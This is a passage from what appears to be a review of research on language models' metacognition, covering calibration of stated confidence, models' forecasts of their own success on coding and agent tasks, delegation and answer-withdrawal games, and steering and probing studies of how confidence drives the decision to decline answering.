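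GPT-6 Sol's high error on MetaMedQA comes largely from the unanswerable questions. Its confidence averaged 97.3%, close to its 94.6% accuracy on the questions with an ordinary right answer. But 148 of its 237 wrong answers were on unanswerable questions, where it chose something other than "I don't know". On the other two benchmarks, which contain no such questions, it was still overconfident by 14 and 8 percentage points.

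GPT-6 Sol therefore still fits the older findings that models are overconfident on average and give mostly high ratings. On MetaMedQA, it gave at least 90% confidence to 93% of its answers, including 180 of the 237 wrong ones. Its answers with 80% to 90% confidence were right only 41% of the time, so a user who took "85% sure" literally would be badly misled. The ratings are still useful for ranking answers, since roughly the most confident half were right 94% of the time.

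### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the models' stated confidence more accurate, because they try other approaches, check their answers and backtrack. But Sha and colleagues concluded that long reasoning harms self-assessment. Liu and colleagues list that study among those that find models far from giving effective confidence judgements.

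Michael and colleagues' results support Yoon and colleagues. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models, although their guesses were hardly any better. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The chat models also wrote out their steps, as the prompt told them to, so that can't be enough for good calibration by itself. But the two groups differed in more than reasoning, since the chat models included small and older ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3. Calculation also helps on LifeEval, and reasoning directly helps with calculation.

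A fairer test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model, as Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did with GPT-6 Sol:

| Questions | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| PubMedQA | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| DiagnosisArena | 0.097 | 0.084 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points and confidence by about 2, so calibration stayed almost unchanged. Discrimination got worse on two benchmarks and better on the third. These results don't show a large benefit or a large harm, at least for a medium amount of reasoning on medical questions.

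The findings of Yoon and colleagues and Sha and colleagues may not conflict. A comparison between reasoning models and chat models reflects every difference in their training. Reasoning for longer on a particular question could therefore worsen calibration even if reasoning models are better calibrated overall.

### Faithful calibration

So far, we have compared stated confidence with accuracy. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared it with the model's internal uncertainty, which they estimated from output consistency. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches that uncertainty. For example, if a model gives the same date in nine out of ten samples and says it is 90% sure, its statement is faithful even if the date is wrong. Yona and colleagues found that models often sounded decisive when their sampled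 answers disagreed.

Faithfulness is closer to metacognition than accuracy is, because it concerns whether the model's report reflects its own processing. Accuracy is more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a date the model gave is right.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B stated more than 80% confidence in their answers to medical questions, whether they were right or wrong. When an answer was wrong, the token probabilities were often spread over several options, but the stated confidence did not reflect this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation in the activations, where a probe could predict how often a model would answer a question correctly,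 but the direction it used was almost unrelated to the direction that carried stated confidence.

Liu and colleagues' survey reports that prompts asking a model to reflect on itself can make its statements more faithful to its internal uncertainty. These gains are hard to measure because researchers must choose what counts as internal uncertainty. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its working, the token probability of C becomes very high, however doubtful the reasoning was. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probability. A mismatch between the two can therefore mean the token probability is misleading.

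### What users take from an answer

Chatbots rarely give a percentage in ordinary conversation, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could do this. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

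When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right, and they were worse than the token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may have expected them to do better.

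In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People gave higher estimates of the models' accuracy when the explanations expressed more confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the token probabilities, people overestimated the models less and became better at spotting wrong answers. Steyvers and Peters suggest that chatbots seldom use such wording unprompted because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain.

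## Can models predict whether they will succeed before they try?

To forecast whether it will answer a question correctly, a model must judge how hard the question is and how well it usually does on similar ones. If it rates its confidence after answering, it can also check the answer, for example by redoing a sum. Forecasts are useful for deciding whether to give an agent an expensive job.

Reasoning models can invalidate the test by solving the problem in their hidden reasoning before they forecast whether they will get it right. Researchers therefore switch reasoning off or use tasks too long to finish before the forecast.

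### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues called their forecast P(IK), the probability that "I know". They had the model answer each question in a trivia dataset 30 times and counted how many answers were right. If the model got 12 right, the true P(IK) was 40%. They then gave the model an extra output that produces a single probability instead of a next token, and trained the whole model to predict P(IK) from the question alone.

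The table gives the AUROC for two versions of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. One was trained only on trivia, and the other was also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python. Neither was trained on the maths word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
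| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well by likelihood of success, but it was much weaker on the other new tasks. Its calibration transferred worse than its discrimination. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and in story completion it gave every item a low probability of success.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions had included none. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% if a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. The forecast therefore reflected more than the topic, but anyone reading the prompt could see that the article helped. Only a small part of the signal was specific to the model making the forecast.

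A model can have a high P(IK), its estimated probability of answering correctly, without knowing the answer. If it is asked for a composite (non-prime) number up to 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, so an accurate P(IK) would be about 75%.

### Judgements of learning

Psychologists often study forecasts through judgements of learning, in which people study something and predict whether they will remember it. *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared 78 people with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The study used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each followed a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or did not ("Bill likes to play golf"). People and models rated how memorable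 the misleading sentence was, from 1 to 10. The people later took a test of whether they recognised the sentences they had read.

People's ratings predicted which sentences they recognised, whereas none of the models' ratings clearly did. But the models never took a memory test themselves, so they were predicting other people's memory, which is closer to a teacher judging how much a class has learned. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review of the human research, treats such judgements separately from judgements about oneself. The people also had an advantage because each was predicting their own memory, while a model could at best predict which sentences are memorable in general.

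The gap between people and models is also uncertain. For sentences in a fitting context, the estimated effect of ratings on recognition was 0.167 for people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.316. For GPT-4o it was 0.045, with an interval from −0.159 to 0.248, which overlaps widely with the interval for people. The study used model versions from the first half of 2024, none of them a reasoning model, so its results may not apply to newer generations.

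### Forecasts on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models' forecasts of their own success. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences. In separate runs, the models tried to solve the problems. The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that had it.

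Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve. Most still tended to give higher probabilities of success to the problems they could solve than to the others (AUROC above 0.5). Barkan and colleagues describe the scores as comparable to those of the chatbots in Cash and colleagues' study of trivia and sketches.

More capable models were not generally better at predicting whether they would succeed. The Claude models were a partial exception, because the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Even so, most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

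### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse jobs that pay 1 for success and lose 1 for failure. If its chance of success is p, its average payoff from accepting is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

It should therefore accept a job only if p is above 50%. Now imagine 100 jobs. The agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 easy jobs and a 20% chance on each of 50 hard ones. We can compare a calibrated agent with an overconfident one:

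| | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for easy jobs | 80% | 95% |
| Forecast for hard jobs | 20% | 60% |
| Jobs accepted | 50 easy | All 100 |
| Profit the agent expects | 30 | 55 |
| Actual average profit | 30 | 0 |

The easy jobs earn 50 × 0.6 = 30 on average, and the hard ones lose the same amount. Both agents rank the jobs identically and have an AUROC of 0.8, but overconfidence costs the second agent its whole profit. It could earn the 30 by refusing any job it gives less than an 80% chance of success.

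Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct Python solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model gave its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It learned the result of every contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in its prompt. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences, in which half the problems were solvable. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract.

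Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profit rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling which problems it could solve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more, though their discrimination improved only slightly.

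All the models remained overconfident after nine contracts. Their decisions in this test were roughly consistent with their forecasts and some aversion to risk, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts. The test was easier than many real decisions because the researchers chose problems that the original group of models had either all solved or all failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising which problems are hard for models in general.

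### Forecasts during long tasks

An agent learns more about a long task as it works, so its forecasts might improve. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software issues. After each tool call, such as running a command, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident during the tasks, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, as their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence also rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

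The most detailed 2026 study is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changing 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another predicted whether it would succeed. When predicting before the attempt, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. When predicting afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution.

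| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the copy that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact setting name that would be hard to find. The copy that saw the finished code estimated 82%, but the code failed. However, 100 tasks are too few to establish the pattern. The confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before the attempt ran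 from 0.50 to 0.75, so even its advantage over chance is uncertain.

Forecasts made partway through were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points on tasks that ended in success and 38 points on those that ended in failure, so the drop did not help identify failures. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study became more confident as they worked. The difference may come from the harder tasks used here, or from having a second copy of the model judge the work. The second copy can read what the first one did but cannot access its activations, which makes this a weaker test of self-monitoring.

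Telling the forecasting copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts by about the same amount whether or not the code worked, so a simple statistical correction would have done better. For the other two, forecasts fell more on failed solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A forecast can be accurate because the model recognises a hard task or because it notices that the current attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguished between these abilities in a small Qwen agent trained to forecast its success in text-based environments. The agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In recorded runs, its forecasts had AUROCs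 of 0.68 to 0.85 across three environments, while a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. A good overall score can therefore be weak evidence that an agent is monitoring its current attempt.

Early signs of trouble may also be misleading. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents doing long research tasks often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence partway through may concern an approach the agent is about to drop.

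Overconfidence persists in the newest models. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on a hidden evaluation. On average, every model overestimated its score, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the models made these forecasts after finishing the work, the result concerns how well they judge completed tasks rather than how well they predict success in advance.

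### Forecasts of time and cost

Agents can also underestimate themselves, for example in how fast they work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs. Most forecasts were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
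|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8-fold |

The agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, which suggests that they weren't giving a stock answer, even though the medians were identical. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that earlier models overestimated times on agent tasks by a factor of 5 to 10, although the tasks were different.

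Agents have no internal clock and must infer time from their context. When GPT-5.6 Sol estimated how long a finished run had taken, its typical error was 1.07-fold with timestamps and other time cues in view and 5.38-fold without them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that GPT-6 Astra could work for a requested time with a typical error of 1.18-fold, far smaller than the error in its forecasts. An agent that can check a clock can stop on time without knowing in advance how long a task will take.

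By contrast, all the models in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) underestimated how many tokens they would use on coding tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Most of the cost came from text that the agents read, often repeatedly, and the amount they would read was harder to predict than the amount they would write.

Some of this error is unavoidable. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest. But agents also waste tokens on tasks they cannot complete with the tools they have. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they continued such tasks until they failed as when they recognised the problem and stopped early.

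## Do models act on their own confidence?

In Barkan and colleagues' contract test, models accepted or declined jobs roughly in line with forecasts they had just written. But a model that has just written "80%" may accept a job only because that is consistent with the number. Researchers use tests in which the model only makes choices to find out whether confidence guides behaviour when nobody asks for a rating.

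Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gives another reason to avoid self-reports. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions of uncertainty by imitating it. Animals can't report their uncertainty, so psychologists give them memory or perception tests of varying difficulty and let them opt out of some trials. An animal that mostly opts out of trials it would have failed may be monitoring its uncertainty, or it may just have learned which trials look hard. Tests on language models must account for the same ambiguity.

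### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman's Delegate Game starts with an ordinary test, in which the model answers every question. The game itself comes later, in a new prompt that opens with a record of 50 other questions, including the model's own answers and whether an imaginary teammate got each question right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

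For example, suppose a model would get 50 out of 100 questions right and has a teammate who gets any question right 60% of the time. If the model passes every question to the teammate, the team averages 60. If it passes questions at random, the team averages between 50 and 60. But if it passes exactly the 50 questions it would get wrong, the team averages 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80. The team can average more than 60 only if the model has some information about which questions it will get wrong.

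This information could come from how hard a question looks, so Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what other variables explain. These variables included the question's subject, its length and the share of its characters that weren't letters. For the science questions, they also included human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

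The game used graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Even with these controls, many of the 17 models were more likely to answer questions they had got right in the ordinary test, and newer models generally did better. But the largest partial correlation was only about 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions.

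Correctness is a noisy measure of a model's confidence, since a model can guess correctly. For the multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also measured confidence by the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The partial correlation between this entropy and the decision to answer or pass reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

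Surface cues often predicted the models' decisions as well as these measures did, and models sometimes used the cues badly. Several were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers to their teammate, even though they had done better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. A model that monitors itself well can still get a poor team score if it passes too rarely. OpenAI's models were strongly biased towards answering, and some models hesitated to pass even to a teammate with a perfect record.

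A model could also pass on the right questions without assessing its confidence. It responds with either an answer or the symbol for passing, so if no answer has a high probability, the symbol can be the most probable response. Ackerman checked this with a version in which some of the models first chose only whether to answer. If a model chose to answer, it was then shown the question again. The link between entropy and the decision was weaker in this version but generally remained.

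The results also support using choices instead of ratings. When Ackerman asked the same models how confident they were, their ratings mostly followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their decisions in the game did.

### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

A model might be able to tell that it knows an answer without being able to anticipate which answer it will give. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can anticipate its answer. The model sees a question from the ordinary test again, with its earlier answer removed. Ackerman tells the model that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it answered before and avoid it.

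Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt, which said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is the extra change in the game as a share of the extra change possible:

score = (change rate in game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its score is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. Many models scored above zero, but even the best made only about half of the possible extra changes.

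Ackerman tested three simpler explanations on the multiple-choice questions:

- A model that chose randomly would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. Nearly all the models did better.
- A model that deliberately chose implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second in the ordinary test. Most models did favour it.
- A model that made its choices noisier would spread its probability more evenly than before. Several models did this, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

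Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed more answers on both sets of questions in a way none of these explanations could account for.

However, a model told that an earlier answer was wrong could also rule out the most plausible option because most people or models would have chosen it. It could then choose the second most plausible option without using information specific to itself. We could test this explanation by comparing how well a model avoids its own earlier answers with how well it avoids another model's.

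The pattern of changes also gives some reason for doubt, because all the models were more likely to change the answers they had been less certain about. A model's most confident answers should be the easiest for it to anticipate, and therefore to avoid.

### Changing an answer after advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence predicts when it will change its answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictional second language model and stated that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was missing.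 The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

The researchers measured Gemma's initial confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. Gemma kept no memory of this measurement, so the measurement couldn't influence its second answer, which is impossible to arrange with people.

We can compare Gemma with an ideal observer, who combines their own confidence c with the accuracy a of advice that disagrees. The probability that their first answer is right is then:

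c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

This is above one half whenever c is greater than a. An ideal observer therefore keeps the answer if they are more confident than the adviser is accurate. Gemma needed to be much more confident than that when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Accuracy of disagreeing adviser | Confidence an ideal observer needs to keep the answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept it half the time |
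|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-choice question carries no information, but it still led Gemma to change most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence. On average, disagreement reduced Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it by about the right amount.

Gemma changed its answers less often when it could see them. When advice contradicted its answers, it changed 39% of those it could see and 85% of those it couldn't. With no advice, it never changed an answer it could see, and it became overconfident in those answers by 21 percentage points.

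Gemma wasn't simply copying its earlier text. In a separate task, it could perfectly identify which of two numbers was even. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its right answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they left the right answer in place. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. Confidence therefore predicts whether a model will change its answer, but its effect is hard to interpret without knowing what else is in the prompt.

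### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's battery has no adviser, and the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Cacioli sorted the 20 models into groups by their choices. Five, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 95% of their answers, and only DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers. Eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of at least 15 percentage points across five tasks. The other six fell in between. Moving the cut-offs for these groups by 5 points would reclassify about half the models.

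Accuracy and this withdrawal gap were only weakly correlated overall (0.16), although Cacioli reports that the models' ranks for the two are largely inverted. Some individual ranks do fit that description. For example, GLM-5 came first for accuracy but ninth for the gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy but second for the gap. But largely inverted ranks would produce a strongly negative correlation, and the published ranks don't show one. Cacioli gives both ranks for 12 of the 19 ranked models, and however the remaining ranks pair up, the rank correlation must lie between about −0.27 and 0.04.

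Cacioli also cites the reversed ranking in the study of open-ended questions as support, but the revised version of that study dropped it. The battery's results are better evidence that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it will withdraw the answers it should.

The gap is also unreliable for very accurate models, because they make so few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, 39 points, partly because its gap was 93 points on the executive-function task, where it got only two of 88 items wrong. Without this task, its average gap would be 26 points.

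One task lets models ask for a hint or decline to answer. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. However, Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1, so it would have got nearly all its direct answers right. Since a hint halves the credit, answering directly was usually the best choice. The task would need harder questions to show whether Sonnet can use its confidence to decide when to ask for help.

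The failure was clearer on six trick questions in the learning task. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and kept and bet on every answer.

### Declining to answer

These experiments show that confidence and choices are related, but something else could cause both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tests more directly whether confidence affects the choice. Its first two phases use the same 1,000 four-option factual questions, but only the second lets the model decline to answer. The prompt in the second phase warns that some questions may have no correct answer, although every question has one.

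The researchers predicted whether the model would decline with a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = a + b × confidence + c × ease

Here confidence is the calibrated token probability of the answer from the first phase. Ease is how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 runs with the options in different orders. The researchers found the values of a, b and c that best fitted each model's choices.

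A model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which x is zero and the probability of declining is one half. For Gemma 3 27B, the best fit was x = 2.69 − 5.57 × confidence − 0.84 × ease. Ease averaged 0.66, so the model's threshold was (2.69 − 0.84 × 0.66) / 5.57, or about 38%. The table gives the results for all four models.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions it declined | Implicit threshold |
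|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |

GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than it appears in the table. The published coefficients for a simpler regression, with confidence as the only predictor, give a threshold of about 56% (2.746 / 4.871).

The effect of confidence on whether GPT-4o declined was about ten times that of ease, topic or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, so the model probably didn't decline mainly because of those other features. But confidence alone predicted its choices only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no better than using the average rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

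GPT-4o's choices about which questions to decline were not very efficient either. It got 36% of the questions wrong when it had to answer all of them, so it could have avoided every error by declining only those. It declined 57%, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% on the full set.

In the fourth phase, the prompt set the confidence required to answer, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The model had to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down. All four models declined more often as the required confidence rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions they declined.

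However, the models didn't apply the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should answer whenever the required confidence is below 80%. At that confidence, the fitted requirement at which a model was equally likely to answer or decline was 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o. All four were therefore more cautious than instructed at this level, at least when confidence is measured from their calibrated token probabilities.

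Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the original prompt, it declined almost no questions, even when the required confidence was 70%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question when the required confidence was 100%. This shows that Gemma can follow such an instruction when it is suitably worded, but not that it usually does.

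### Steering the decision

The third phase changes the model's activations directly. The researchers took questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in the second phase and calculated a margin for each, the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of declining. They chose 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, then subtracted the average activations for the low-margin questions from those for the high-margin questions. The resulting vector should point towards higher confidence.

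They then gave Gemma 500 other questions while adding or subtracting this vector. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. The steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40, around the middle of the network, where steering had the largest effect. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59% under low-confidence steering to 54% under high-confidence steering, as we would expect if high-confidence steering led it to answer questions it had been less sure about.

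To investigate how steering worked, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between the answers and the option to decline, and another 26% to a change in how often Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

The vector may not isolate confidence, because it came from margins between answering and declining. High-margin questions had higher average answer confidence than low-margin ones (64% versus 29%), but also a lower average probability of declining (12% versus 27%). Part of the vector's effect could therefore come from directly changing the model's tendency to decline, without changing anything that represents how likely an answer is to be right.

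The mediation analysis has a similar weakness. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it declined whenever declining was more probable than its best answer. The main intermediate variable was the change in the gap between these two probabilities. This nearly restates the outcome, so it's not surprising that it explained most of the effect.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* argues that a steering vector should come from the same situation in which researchers apply it. The researchers used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the vector couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones or answered questions from declined ones. They also balanced the positions of the chosen answers. When they adjusted the mediation analysis for question difficulty, the shift in probability still accounted for about 70% of the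 effect. These controls make difficulty an unlikely explanation, but they don't separate confidence from a tendency to decline. A vector from the first phase, when the model had no option to decline, would test this better.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used such a vector in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The model answered questions and rated its confidence in words, with no mention of declining. Kumaran compared its activations just after the answer for the 100 questions with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, then removed the part of the difference shared with a similar vector for token probability. This left a vector specific to stated confidence.

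In a later prompt, Gemma saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or decline. Steering towards low stated confidence made it decline more often. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma declined only about 15% of the time without steering. This result largely answers the objection about margins, because the researcher built the vector without using the option to decline. The vector may still represent something other than the chance of being right, such as how willing the model is to stand by its answer.

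### What stated confidence predicts

The four-phase study also found that a model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability, difficulty and topic. After the first phase, they showed each model its answer and asked for a rating from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For GPT-4o, adding these ratings raised the pseudo-R² from 0.15 to 0.22 in the second phase. The improvement was significant for all four models in both the second and fourth phases, although it was tiny for DeepSeek in the fourth. The result was unexpected because the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

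The study interprets this as a sign, though not proof, of second-order processing, because the model has to evaluate an answer it has already given. If stated confidence were mainly an evaluation of whether the answer is right, we would also expect it to identify right answers better.

Kumaran tested eight models, four of them reasoning models, to compare how well confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer and whether the answer was right. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability showed no reliable difference between the two predictions.

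This gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model declined whenever its estimate fell below 60%, the estimate would predict its decisions perfectly, even if it predicted correctness badly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would decline, with a typical AUROC of 0.64, but it identified right answers no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer.

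This conclusion depends on whether token probability is a good measure of the evidence for an answer. That is less plausible for reasoning models, where stated confidence identified right answers better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons. The prompts could also explain part of the result. Kumaran showed the model its previous answer both when asking for its confidence and when asking whether to commit, so the model's reaction to seeing that answer could affect both responses. That reaction can't fully explain the result in the four-phase study, where the model didn't see its previous answer when it decided whether to decline.

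## What inside a model produces its confidence?

A probe trained on a model's activations often predicts its errors better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* measured this in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked the model each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it answered correctly, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When questions were grouped by success rate, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. The two probes used almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

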